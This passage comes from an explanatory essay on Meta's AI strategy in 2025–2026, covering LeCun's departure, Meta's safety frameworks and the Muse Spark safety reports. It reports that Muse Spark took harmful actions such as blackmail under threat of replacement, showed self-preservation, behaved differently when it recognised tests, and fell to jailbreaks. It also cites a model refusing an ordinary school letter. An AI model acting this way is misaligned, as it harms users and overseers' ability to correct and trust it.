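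Zuckerberg had given much the same reasons a year earlier, in an interview reported in Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab*. He wanted "the smallest group of people who can fit the whole thing in their heads", and few managers, because people's technical skills start to decay once they become managers. He had spent a lot of time meeting leading researchers himself, looking for those he thought would do well at Meta and might be at a stage of their careers when it could offer them something better. Besides money, he offered more computing power per researcher than any other lab, and he set no deadlines.

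Wang had so few managers that more than 200 researchers reported directly to him, according to 虎嗅网. Giving each of them ten minutes a week would have taken over 33 hours, so he can't have supervised them in the ordinary sense. He described his role as closer to a coach's, and compared research to digging for diamonds, where a few finds are worth more than all the rest combined.

This is close to LeCun's own way of running a lab, which he summed up as hiring the best people and getting out of their way. But LeCun thought Wang was unqualified. He told Heikkilä that Wang learned fast and knew what he didn't know, but had no experience of research or of what would be "attractive or repulsive to a researcher".

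Even so, Meta kept hiring from its rivals. In August 2026 it recruited Luke Metz, who had rejoined OpenAI earlier that year after a period at the start-up Thinking Machines (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*).

Witman reports that Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, took Wang aside several times at the end of 2025 to warn him that the company would be in serious financial trouble if the new model was bad. Zuckerberg was then discussing an investment that he roughly put at $100 billion or $200 billion. By October 2026, Meta expected to spend between $130 billion and $145 billion on capital projects that year.

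### The split into four groups

In July 2025 Zuckerberg made Shengjia Zhao, one of the recruits from OpenAI, chief scientist of the new superintelligence group. Zhao had been a key contributor to GPT-4. LeCun was still chief scientist of FAIR, but Zhao was to guide the research that Zuckerberg was spending the money on.

In August Wang divided MSL into four groups:

- TBD Lab, which Wang led himself, trained Meta's large models.
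- FAIR, under Robert Fergus, remained the main research group.
- Products and Applied Research, under Friedman, put the models into things that consumers use.
- MSL Infra built and maintained the technical infrastructure.

The plan assigned FAIR to develop ideas that the company could later use to train larger models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun now reports to Alexandr Wang*. This made FAIR a supplier to the LLM project, which LeCun, its chief scientist, thought would never reach human-level intelligence. The office layout also suggested that FAIR was secondary. TBD Lab sat next to Zuckerberg's desk, in an area that staff needed a special badge to enter, while FAIR's researchers were spread over eight cities and LeCun worked from New York.

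LeCun now reported to Wang, who was less than half his age. When Heikkilä asked him about this, he first said that he was used to working with young people. When she pressed him, he said that Wang was not telling him what to do: "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do." If that is accurate, LeCun kept most of his freedom in his own research and mainly lost influence. In 2023 he had put a proposal about LLMs to Zuckerberg in a lunch queue. By late 2025 Zuckerberg was surrounded by people who built LLMs for a living, and he had no reason to consult someone who considered LLMs a mistake.

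### Publication review and job cuts at FAIR

A dispute over publishing began in the autumn. Citing two people familiar with the matter, Huang and Weinberg reported in *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir* that FAIR's work would need an additional review before publication, and that some members of the lab resented this. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* gives the same account but cites six sources, and adds that LeCun considered stepping down in September, partly because of Zhao's appointment.

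A Meta spokesperson denied part of the story, saying that research was one of the division's pillars and that the company had not prevented anyone from publishing, according to heise's *FAIR*. The denial is compatible with the original report, because a lab can add a review and still let every paper through eventually. But a delay can still hurt researchers who are competing to be first with a result, especially those who also supervise doctoral students at a university. FAIR had hired many of its senior people on terms that let them do this alongside their work at the lab.

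The change affected the public release of the lab's results, which LeCun told Heikkilä had been one of his conditions for joining in 2013, along with keeping his professorship and not moving to California. He gave this account twelve years after the conversation it describes and shortly after a quarrel about publication, but the lab's behaviour over those years is consistent with it.

The reported motive for the review was commercial. According to heise, Meta wanted FAIR's scientists to put more effort into products and less into publishing, since other companies could also benefit from what they published. Sherwood News also describes pressure on the group over the direction of its work. Nothing in these reports suggests that Meta was worried about publishing dangerous knowledge. A company may introduce a review because it fears either competitors or catastrophe, so the review alone is not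 a sign that Meta had changed its mind about risk.

In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from the AI division, which employed roughly 3,000 people. The layoffs included some of FAIR's senior directors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Yann Lecun exits company* (2025). Meta also let FAIR's robotics team go, which LeCun later named as one of Zuckerberg's decisions he disagreed with, according to *Meta's former chief scientist Yann LeCun says he hated being a manager*. His objection is understandable, because a lab that wants machines to understand the physical world needs somewhere to test them, and robots are the obvious place.

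FAIR was still one of MSL's four groups in late 2026, but it had lost its founder, its robotics team and several senior directors. These losses probably weakened any imprint that depended on people. An open lab's written routines are easier to keep when people leave, but the extra review had changed the most important of them.

### Why LeCun left

The Financial Times reported LeCun's plans to leave Meta on 11 November 2025, and he confirmed them eight days later in a memo to colleagues. He would stay until the end of the year. In a post quoted by SiliconANGLE, he wrote that his start-up would continue the research on advanced machine intelligence he had pursued at FAIR, at New York University and elsewhere. He added that some uses of this research would overlap with Meta's commercial interests, but many would not.

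LeCun was blunter with Heikkilä, saying that staying at Meta had become politically difficult. He said Zuckerberg liked his work on world models, but the people hired for the superintelligence project were "completely LLM-pilled". He thought many people at Meta, perhaps including Wang, would have liked him to stop saying in public that LLMs were a dead end on the way to superintelligence. He said his integrity as a scientist did not allow him to change his mind "because some dude thinks I'm wrong".

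LeCun also had practical reasons for leaving. World models might be useful for jet engines and heavy industry, but Meta was not interested in those uses, and he had no trouble finding investors. In December he told a conference in Paris that Silicon Valley was "completely hypnotized" by generative AI and that he had to leave the area to do this kind of research, according to Fortune (2025).

LeCun's account of his departure fits what others had reported before he gave it. The dispute over publication, the job cuts and his demotion in all but title were already public, and SiliconANGLE cites a Bloomberg report that he had "clashed with others internally". He did have an incentive to present his departure as a matter of principle, because he was raising money and his investors would have preferred to hear that he had left because he was right about LLMs.

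Neither SiliconANGLE nor Heikkilä's long article gives an explanation from Meta. The best indication of the company's attitude is that it planned to work with LeCun's start-up, according to both LeCun and a person familiar with the plans cited in Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025). Companies do not usually form partnerships with people whose opinions embarrass them, so whatever had gone wrong, Meta still thought the research worth having.

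Existential risk was not among the reasons LeCun gave Heikkilä for leaving, or among the disputes the press had reported, which concerned LLMs, the freedom to publish and who was in charge. Wang's public warnings about superintelligence came a year after LeCun announced his departure, so they can't have caused it. The two men may have disagreed about risk in private. But LeCun freely criticised Wang's youth and inexperience and Meta's conduct over Llama 4, and he had spent a decade attacking people who feared superintelligence. If he had left because Meta was starting to share their fears, he would surely have said so.

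### AMI Labs

LeCun named his company Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, or AMI Labs, and based it in Paris. He became executive chairman and left the job of chief executive to Alexandre LeBrun, the co-founder of Nabla, a French company that makes AI software for doctors. "I'm both too disorganized for this, and also too old," LeCun told Heikkilä. He had a similar role at Meta after 2018, when somebody else managed the organisation and he set the direction of research.

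Several of his colleagues came from Meta. Mike Rabbat left FAIR to run the work on world models, and Pascale Fung left it to become chief research and innovation officer. Laurent Solly, a senior Meta executive in Europe, became chief operating officer. Saining Xie, the chief science officer, had worked at FAIR some years earlier.

AMI Labs first hoped to raise €500 million (about $586 million), which Fortune said would be one of the largest sums ever for an AI company with no product. In March 2026 it announced that it had raised $1.03 billion at a $3.5 billion valuation, from investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment firm.

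Its design starts from V-JEPA, a model that LeCun's group developed at Meta and that learns from video. He also wants the system to use what he calls emotions, meaning evaluations based on past experience. As an example, he told Heikkilä that if he pinched her, she would expect pain the next time he reached for her arm and would pull away. In the terms of his 2022 paper, her critic would have learned to predict a cost. He expected small versions of the system within a year and larger ones within a few years.

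The funding gave LeCun a second chance to show that objective-driven AI works. Meta lost the idea, however, because some of the people best able to attempt it now worked for another company. The leaders who remained at Meta were building LLMs, which LeCun considered impossible to control reliably.

### Did views on risk affect who came and who left?

None of these accounts identifies anyone whom Meta hired or lost in 2025 because of views on existential risk. Zuckerberg explained his choice of people in terms of technical ability, small teams and computing power, and LeCun explained his departure in terms of LLMs and politics. This is only moderately good evidence that views on extinction played no part, because a chief executive promoting a new product would be unlikely to volunteer that he had screened researchers for them. But Zuckerberg and Wang seem to have had no need to screen researchers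 this way, since the qualities they mentioned are enough to explain the hires.

Before joining Meta, Friedman was a host of a secretive AI security summit that Scale held in Utah in November 2023, according to Goldman. This hints at an interest in the subject. But "security" often means protecting models from theft or keeping them away from hostile states, and someone can care about both without thinking that AI might escape human control.

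Dawn Song, who had signed the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk, is the clearest case of someone who joined Meta to work on safety. But she arrived a year after the main round of hiring and brought enough specialists to staff a start-up, so Meta had good reason to want her whether or not it agreed with the statement.

Hiring can change what an organisation believes even if nobody asks recruits about their beliefs. The eleven researchers named in the memo came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all signed the extinction statement. The recruits would at least have heard the arguments for taking the risk seriously. But the researchers most worried about it may have been the least willing to join a company whose chief AI scientist had called such fears preposterous. There is no survey of MSL's staff to show which effect was stronger.

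The recruits' confidence in LLMs probably mattered more. Zuckerberg filled the division with people chosen for their skill with LLMs, and most of them evidently thought LLMs might lead to superintelligence, or they would not have joined a project to build it that way. Someone who believes this can still be a risk skeptic, by trusting that developers will find ways to control whatever they build, but can't use one of LeCun's main reasons for dismissing the risk, which was that LLMs are a dead end.

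## 2025–2026: what Meta's safety rules and model releases show

Meta publishes the tests it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, so its written rules are easier to examine than its researchers' beliefs. It rewrote those tests in April 2026, less than five months after LeCun confirmed that he was leaving.

### The Responsible AI team and the Seoul commitments

Meta had a Responsible AI team before it published any rules on catastrophic risks. In its submission for the Bletchley Park summit in autumn 2023, Meta (2023) told the British government that it continued to invest in the team. Within weeks it broke up the team, though it said the members would keep working on responsible development.

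Meta broke up the team while LeCun was chief scientist, but this is weak evidence that his skepticism about extinction risk influenced the decision. Meta's submission described the team's subjects as privacy, fairness, accountability and transparency. A risk skeptic can care about all of these, and work on them would not have done much to address extinction risk. The episode does show how Meta treated safety staff when it was in a hurry.

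Better evidence comes from May 2024, when Meta and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, a set of written rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The companies also agreed to define the point at which a risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that point. Meta had not signed the one-sentence statement on extinction a year earlier, but it now had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to name the catastrophes it would try to prevent.

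### The framework of February 2025

Meta met the deadline with a week to spare. *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), the post that introduced the new rules, also called open-sourcing AI "not optional" and essential to American leadership.

In the framework itself, Meta (2025) covered two kinds of danger: cyberattacks, and chemical and biological weapons. It listed six outcomes to prevent. They included an AI system that breaks into a well-defended corporate network without human help, fraud that does widespread economic damage, and a small group with little training that succeeds in making a known weapon. For each outcome, staff wrote threat scenarios, which are descriptions of how somebody might bring it about. They then assigned each model to one of three levels:

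- **Moderate.** The model gives no significant help with any scenario, and Meta may release it.
- **High.** The model helps significantly but not enough for anyone to carry out a scenario. Meta does not release it, limits access to a core research team and tries to lower the risk.
- **Critical.** The model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and Meta cannot reduce the risk. Meta stops development and limits access to a few experts.

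A model uniquely enables a scenario if the scenario would not occur without that model. The Center for AI Policy, an American group that campaigned for binding safety rules, asked what would happen if another company's model could do the same thing. Suppose Meta and a rival had each trained a model that could help beginners build the same weapon. Neither model would uniquely enable the scenario, so Meta's would not be rated critical. Read literally, the rules would not rate it high either, because that level was for models that did *not* enable a scenario. Meta would presumably have treated such a model as dangerous anyway, but the rules did not require it to.

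Staff could also move a model down from critical to high. When a model appeared to enable a scenario, they were to pause and look for other obstacles to the catastrophe. If they found any, they could add these to the framework as new scenarios and lower the model's rating. This is reasonable up to a point, since someone with a recipe for a pathogen may still be unable to make it. But it allowed Meta to change what counted as dangerous after seeing a test result.

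The framework does not list loss of control among its risks. Meta defined threat modelling as working out how "threat actors" could use a model, which excluded AI systems acting on their own. The framework mentions deception only as something that might make test results unreliable, and automated AI research as something that might make a model more capable. Meta said it wanted to focus on urgent outcomes rather than "theoretical risks" that might not plausibly arise from "the technology we are actually building".

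That explanation closely resembles LeCun's argument that nobody could have made the turbojet safe before inventing it. Other developers did not find the subject too theoretical. A day later, Google DeepMind revised its own framework to include the risk that a model might deliberately deceive its overseers. The Center for AI Policy thought it strange that Meta considered only misuse when experts expected AI agents to be a major trend that year.

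There is no evidence that LeCun wrote or reviewed the passage. He had told the Senate that his work did not involve developing policies, and a lawyer might have preferred a narrow scope regardless of his views. But the framework shows that in LeCun's last year at Meta, skepticism about AI risk shaped the company's official rules as well as his own posts.

### What Meta rewrote in April 2026

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the replacement on 8 April, the day the company launched Muse Spark, the first model from MSL. The new document, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, ends with a log of changes. The table lists those changes and some differences that the log leaves out.

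| Subject | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Not covered | A third risk area, beside cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons |
| Source of the threat | People who misuse a model | People, or the AI system itself |
| Main test of danger | Would the model "uniquely enable" a scenario? | Could it "substantially contribute" to one? |
| Critical level | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
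| High level | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Who approves a release | An unnamed leadership team | The chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk |
| Outside testing | Outside experts where relevant | Outside experts where appropriate; published reports describe the access they had |
| Open weights | Meta intends to keep releasing models openly | Meta may share weights if its rules permit |

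Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer steer, change, confine or switch off an AI system with real power in the world, and have no practical way to recover that ability. It looks for the failure of two safeguards that most of the disasters that might follow would have to get past: the ability to judge a system before deployment and the ability to monitor it afterwards. It does not try to list the disasters themselves. In a footnote, Meta says it assumes that "catastrophic harm would eventually materialize" if an AI system stopped performing as intended.

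LeCun had assumed the opposite in 2019, when he argued that people could always correct a machine whose objective turned out badly. The new framework, seven years later, also lists threats that Meta thinks need more research before it can set thresholds for them. One is an AI system that copies its own weights out of the company. Another is a system that acquires money or computing power as an "instrumental means" to its objectives. Russell had described this second threat to LeCun in his argument about instrumental convergence, which LeCun said was relevant only in a fantasy world.

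The tests for loss of control have two stages. A model reaches the first if it can consistently finish software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more, change its performance when it is being tested, or carry out a second task alongside the one it was given without doing either badly. Meta then checks whether the model can do the work of a senior research engineer at the company or hide its actions from a monitoring system. The second stage also includes a rough measure of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces stronger AI systems. Meta would conclude that progress had sped up substantially if a model reached the top of new benchmarks within six months of their publication, in several fields and more than once in 18 months.

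The 2026 text drops "stop" and "do not release" from its headings for release decisions, but this is a smaller retreat than it sounds. The 2025 text already let Meta continue once it had reduced the risk to moderate, and the 2026 text still forbids deployment until it has done so. A model also reaches the upper risk levels more easily now, because it only has to be a material factor in a scenario, not an indispensable one. The first cyber scenario used to involve a network with the best available protection and now involves one with typical protection. Meta also closed the gap that the Center for AI Policy had noticed. It still counts only harms that nobody can cause with existing tools, but it no longer includes other general-purpose AI among those tools.

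The framework also covers more models. Meta's 2025 glossary defined frontier AI as models that exceed the most advanced existing models, which Llama 4 probably never did. The 2026 definition includes any model likely to be more capable in a risk area than Meta's own earlier models, and any trained with at least 10^26 operations. The first criterion is more useful because a new model can be more dangerous than earlier ones without needing more computing power to train. Fortune (2026) reported Meta's claim that it could now match a Llama 4 model with less than a tenth of the computing power.

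A weakness of the new rules is that Wang, as chief AI officer, supervises the director of alignment and risk while also leading the lab that trains the models. If he and the director decide that the safeguards on a high-risk model are good enough, the framework does not require them to consult an outsider.

The new rules also don't prove that Meta's leaders had come to fear losing control of AI, because a California law could explain them. Governor Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047, signed a milder bill by the same senator, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers in California to publish a safety framework, report on the risks of new models, send the state summaries of the risks of using models internally, and protect whistleblowers. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control. Meta's 2026 framework covers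 all these points, sometimes in nearly the same words. For example, it invites employees to report any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety".

Meta would therefore have had to write something about loss of control no matter who ran its AI division. But the law did not require the footnote about eventual catastrophe or the research list that includes instrumental goals, which suggests that the people who drafted the framework took the subject seriously.

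### Muse Spark's test results

Meta's first report under the new rules, the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, is dated 28 April, twenty days after the launch.

Before adding safeguards, Meta rated Muse Spark as probably high-risk for chemical and biological weapons, because it could not rule out that a public release would contribute to one of its scenarios. It then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and set up systems to detect people who kept trying. With these safeguards, Meta rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower" and released the model in its assistant, Meta AI. It gave the risks of cyberattacks and loss of control the same rating.

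The report compares Muse Spark with three rival models. All the figures below are percentages.

| Test | What it measures | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioTIER | Dangerous biology requests refused | 98.0 | 75.4 | 95.4 | 59.2 |
| CyBench | Hacking challenges solved at the first attempt | 65.4 | – | 93.0 | – |
| MASK | Honesty under pressure | 89.1 | 90.3 | 83.4 | 44.1 |
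| Agentic Misalignment | Harmful acts by an AI agent under pressure | 47.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 51.4 |
| StrongREJECT v2 | Attacks that got past the safeguards | 44.6 | 37.6 | 31.7 | 81.7 |
| AgentHarm | Harmful multi-step tasks carried out | 26.0 | 10.2 | 8.2 | 21.6 |

Muse Spark refused 98% of requests in the biology tests, well above the 80% that Meta's framework gives as an example of an acceptable rate. But Meta tested the finished product, with its extra layers of protection, so the figure does not show how the model would behave without them.

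The hacking result is harder to interpret because the framework allows ten attempts at each simple challenge. A model is exempt from harder tests if it solves fewer than 75% of these challenges in every category, but one that solves 65.4% at the first attempt could easily pass 75% with nine more. Meta has better evidence from CyScenarioBench, a more realistic test in which Muse Spark solved none of the ten scenarios.

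Anthropic's Agentic Misalignment test makes a model an agent in a fictional company and puts it under pressure, for example by letting it discover that a manager plans to replace it. The score is the share of trials in which the model then does something harmful, such as blackmail. Two of the three rival models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0%, while Muse Spark scored 47.7%. Muse Spark passed because Meta's framework accepts scores up to 50%. Meta published that limit on the day it launched the model and does not explain why it chose it.

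Meta writes in the report that Muse Spark showed some tendency towards "self-preservation and resistance to discontinuation" in controlled settings. LeCun and Zador had argued that AI would have no survival instinct unless somebody gave it one, and probably nobody at Meta did so on purpose. LeCun could answer that he always considered LLMs hard to control, but that would hardly reassure Meta, which builds its AI products on them. However, a model that behaves badly in a contrived scenario may not do so in actual use. Meta also found that Muse Spark struggled to pursue a hidden objective without doing noticeably worse at its main task.

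Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported that Muse Spark recognised evaluations more often than any model it had tested before. A model that detects a test can behave better than usual, and Meta's own framework lists this as a route to loss of control. Meta examined 20 evaluations and found that awareness had affected the model's behaviour in three, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch. Meta conceded that a sufficiently sophisticated model could make the whole evaluation look credible, and that tests of behaviour could not rule this out.

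Meta was less careful in its announcement, which said that its evaluations "confirm" that Muse Spark lacked the autonomy to pose such risks. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that Meta looked for dangerous autonomy and did not find it. The model's poor results on research tasks make that negative finding fairly convincing. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, it scored 15.8%, compared with 52.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, although Meta suspected that Claude had memorized some of the winning solutions.

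Later versions of Muse Spark received similar ratings. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* found that a version in which several agents reason together had the same risk levels. In July, Meta (2026) again reported a high risk before safeguards for Muse Spark 1.1, and a moderate or lower risk of loss of control.

This is far more detail than LeCun gave the Senate about Llama 2. Meta has now published results that embarrass it, which is one of the better signs that the framework affects how people at the company work.

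### Closed models and open ones

Meta did not release the weights of Muse Spark. Quartz (2026) called this a departure for a company that had built its AI identity around Llama, and reported that Meta hoped to open-source future versions. An unnamed executive admitted that the model trailed its rivals in some respects and called it "an early data point on our trajectory". Zuckerberg promised on launch day that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

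The safety report would have justified keeping the model closed, whether or not safety was Meta's motive. Meta relied partly on watching for suspicious users, which it can do only while the model runs on Meta's computers.

Four months later, on 10 August, Meta returned to open models with Muse Glimmer, a family of small models with up to about 30 billion parameters, designed to run on a laptop. Zuckerberg published a long essay alongside the release, criticising American restrictions that he thought helped foreign labs (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). Muse Glimmer has an Apache 2.0 licence, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*. This licence is more permissive than Llama's because it has no special rule for large competitors and no list of banned uses.

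Constellation Research attributed the return to openness to a sharp rise in the cost of running AI models and to business customers wanting control over the models they used. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that on the same day, Meta promised to open the weights of its stronger Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks.

Meta did not extend the promise to everything it built. When it released Muse Spark 1.3 in early September, it would not say whether it would open the weights, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). In October, it released two models in four days and treated them differently.

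The stronger model, Muse Wonder, came out on 12 October, according to Meta's announcement. A copy of the press release on another site is dated 15 October, which may explain why accounts differ. Developers can use Muse Wonder through Meta's API, but a larger version, Muse Wonder Full, was at first available only to subscribers to the company's programming tool, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full*. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Wang gave security and performance as the reasons for keeping Muse Wonder proprietary.

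Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October, about nine weeks after promising it. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta said that it wanted everyone to have access to the best models, including the freedom to run them at home, and that open weights help safety research across the field. The licence is more restrictive than Muse Glimmer's and lets "many developers" use the model for free.

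The model has 816 billion parameters, about twice as many as the largest Llama 3.1, but uses only 42 billion of them for each token. At one byte per parameter, the file is 816 gigabytes, which fits in the combined memory of two high-end Apple desktop computers. Anyone who can afford the two computers can run the model without Meta or anyone else seeing what they do with it.

Meta's record with the earlier versions makes this release hard to assess. Both Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1 were high-risk before safeguards, and Muse Spark Open appears to be a version of their successor. Once the weights are public, users can leave out any filters Meta built into its own products. The model would still refuse some requests because of its training, but Lermen and his colleagues undid that training in Llama 2 for less than $200. Retraining a model of this size would cost more, though Meta recommends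 a toolkit for doing so in its post.

Meta's April framework requires testers to assume that users of an open model may retrain it, and the company gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training. Meta reported that the model met the thresholds of the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, apparently a newer version of the April rules. That could well be true. For example, Meta filters dangerous material out of its training data, and users can't easily restore knowledge that a model never had. But Meta published the detailed results in a model card alongside the weights, with a full evaluation report still to come, so outsiders could not check the results before the release became irreversible.

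Meta was still giving away powerful models in 2026, after LeCun had left, and Muse Glimmer's licence is about as open as he could have wanted. But Meta now keeps its best model, Muse Wonder, for itself. In 2024 it released Llama 3.1, then its strongest model, and Zuckerberg explained that Meta could afford to because it did not sell access to models. Now it has an API and subscribers, so giving away Muse Wonder would cost it money.

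The security concern is harder to reconcile with Meta's earlier position, because LeCun and Zuckerberg had both argued that openness makes AI safer. If Wang meant that Muse Wonder would be dangerous in the wrong hands, Meta has given up that argument for its most capable systems. He may instead have meant that rivals might copy it, which would be a commercial reason.

### How outsiders judged Meta

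On 18 July 2025, less than three weeks after Zuckerberg created MSL, Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter requires signatories to assess four risks, including loss of control, and to report to the European Commission. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed.

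Kaplan's objection was about regulation, and he did not say that loss of control was imaginary. Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, so Meta could have accepted the part about severe risks and rejected the rest, but it chose not to. Wang was already in charge of its AI work by then. Nine months later, Meta's own framework covered loss of control and most of the code's other severe risks, though not large-scale manipulation. Meta seems to have objected more to having the Commission check its work than to examining these risks.

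Releasing its models openly would not have exempted Meta from the Act's main safety duties. Constantin points out that the open-source exemption does not cover frontier models. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and training the largest Llama 3.1 model took almost four times as many.

The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades the leading developers. Meta got an F in the first edition, in December 2024, and a D in both July and December 2025. The institute campaigns against the race to superintelligence, so it was unlikely to be sympathetic to a company that fought safety laws. But it graded Meta's rivals by the same criteria, and Anthropic and OpenAI consistently did better.

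Meta's grade rose from F to D while LeCun was still chief scientist. The February 2025 framework probably contributed, since Meta had no such document when the panel awarded the first grade. All three editions came out before the 2026 framework and the Muse reports. The index also separately grades existential safety, which covers a company's plans for keeping superintelligent systems under control. Meta failed that category in July 2025, but no other company got more than a D.

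## July 2025 to December 2026: what Meta's leaders and LeCun said about superintelligence

In July 2025, Meta failed the existential-safety category of the AI Safety Index. At the end of that month, Zuckerberg published a letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, describing his vision of the technology.

### Zuckerberg's letter and Wang's earlier paper

Zuckerberg wrote in the letter, which VentureBeat printed, that "developing superintelligence is now in sight." He said Meta had begun to see its AI systems improving themselves over the previous few months, and that the improvement was slow for now but undeniable.

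Zuckerberg also accepted that superintelligence would bring new safety risks. According to 凤凰网's *小扎炮轰AI末日论！超级智能要人人可用，少数人控制才危险* (2026), he promised to share the benefits as widely as possible but to decide carefully which capabilities Meta should open. He had expressed similar caution about releases to Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024, but his forecast had changed more. LeCun, who was still chief scientist of FAIR, thought LLMs would never reach human-level intelligence, while Zuckerberg was now saying that Meta's existing systems had started to improve themselves.

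Wang had gone further before he joined Meta. In March 2025 he published "Superintelligence Strategy" with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, the group behind the 2023 statement on extinction. They compared superintelligence to nuclear weapons. They argued that if one country seemed about to build an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and perhaps eventually by bombing data centres. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and hoped the threat of sabotage would deter any country from trying. They also wanted governments to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists, which is hard to do if developers publish the weights of very powerful models.

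Much of this argument would hold even if AI always obeyed its owners. The blogger thezvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, observes that imminent superintelligence threatens the power of everyone who isn't developing it, whether or not it could kill them. He adds that people who see no existential risk are "very wrong". *Superintelligence Strategy* has three authors, and it doesn't show how strongly each of them felt about each part. But Wang put his name to it three months before Zuckerberg hired him, so he clearly considered superintelligence near and dangerous before he joined Meta.

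### "The Future is for Everyone"

By the summer of 2026 the leading labs had begun to hold back their strongest models. Only vetted institutions could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, for example, according to 凤凰网. Zuckerberg attacked the thinking behind such restrictions in the Wall Street Journal on 28 July. He wrote that the defining question "isn't whether superintelligence will exist, but who will have access to it", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*. On 10 August he expanded the piece into a long essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*.

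Near the start of the essay, he says he is surprised that many AI developers' talk is "so filled with doom". He does not understand why anyone who believes AI will eliminate most jobs and much of humanity's relevance would rush to build it. This resembles his 2017 complaint about "doomsday scenarios", but here the doom is unemployment and irrelevance, and he is questioning his rivals' motives. It is a fair question for OpenAI and Anthropic, though their answer would be weak evidence of how dangerous AI is.

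Zuckerberg later lists the concerns that Meta is working on, including job losses, cyberattacks, biological weapons and government surveillance. The last on the list is making sure that "humanity maintains control over superintelligence". In a later section on existential risk, he describes the fear that AI might gain enough power to put humanity in peril. LeCun had called such fears preposterous, but Zuckerberg treats them as a problem to solve and proposes a solution.

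He begins with alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He says the conventional plan is to perfect a single benevolent superintelligence. He calls this "fundamentally flawed" because people's values conflict, and any single system would have to put some people's values above others'. He proposes instead giving everyone an AI agent that shares its owner's goals. These agents would compete with and restrain one another, as people and businesses do in an economy.

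Many researchers who worry about control do not hold the view he criticises. Russell's proposal for machines that remain uncertain about what people want only requires people to agree that they should be able to switch the machine off, even if they disagree about the good life.

Zuckerberg's argument is stronger when he warns about concentrated power. He writes that hoping for an absolute ruler to be kind has not gone well historically, and some of his competitors agree. 凤凰网 reports that Sam Altman had said a few months earlier that wanting to be the one who controls very powerful AI was itself dangerous.

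The essay illustrates the balance of power with lawyers. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today, when one side can often afford much better representation. Zuckerberg makes the same argument about cybersecurity, where an AI that could break into almost any system would be dangerous if only one person had it but would help everyone repair their systems if it were widely available.

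Zuckerberg's argument works for lawyers because each side can answer the other, a judge decides, and the loser can usually appeal. It doesn't work for biological weapons, and he doesn't claim that giving everyone a superintelligent biologist would cancel out the danger. He proposes tighter control of physical materials and faster approval of new medicines instead. He writes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades without this often becoming a significant problem, and that Meta should change its strategy if harmful examples begin to appear. That reasoning makes sense only if people can still respond after the first serious example. LeCun had used similar reasoning to defend open models to the Senate.

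The balance is also less secure against an AI system than against a monopoly held by one person. Millions of agents with different owners may all run on copies of the same model. If that model has a hidden tendency to deceive people, every copy has it, so the agents are poor guards against one another. Zuckerberg sees part of this problem, since he says it would help to have several leading labs whose models have different values.

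### Trust as proof of alignment

Zuckerberg thinks the market will produce agents that people can trust. He complains that one leading model refused to help with a letter to prospective parents at a school because it considered standardised testing unethical. He argues that people won't give sensitive tasks to an agent that acts on a company's values against their interests, so companies that want customers have to align their agents with their users. He concludes that if billions of people are using and scrutinising such agents, developers "will have solved alignment to individuals' interests".

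Companies do have this incentive, and it probably makes agents more obedient in everyday use. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because a user who can tell whether an agent ordered the right ingredients for a cake still can't tell how the agent would behave if it controlled a data centre and expected somebody to replace it.

Meta's own test results are a counterexample. Muse Spark was already in Meta's consumer assistant when the company reported that the model took harmful actions at a high rate in a test of agents under pressure. The public can adopt a product with that flaw for years, because hardly anyone will ever put the assistant in a situation that triggers it.

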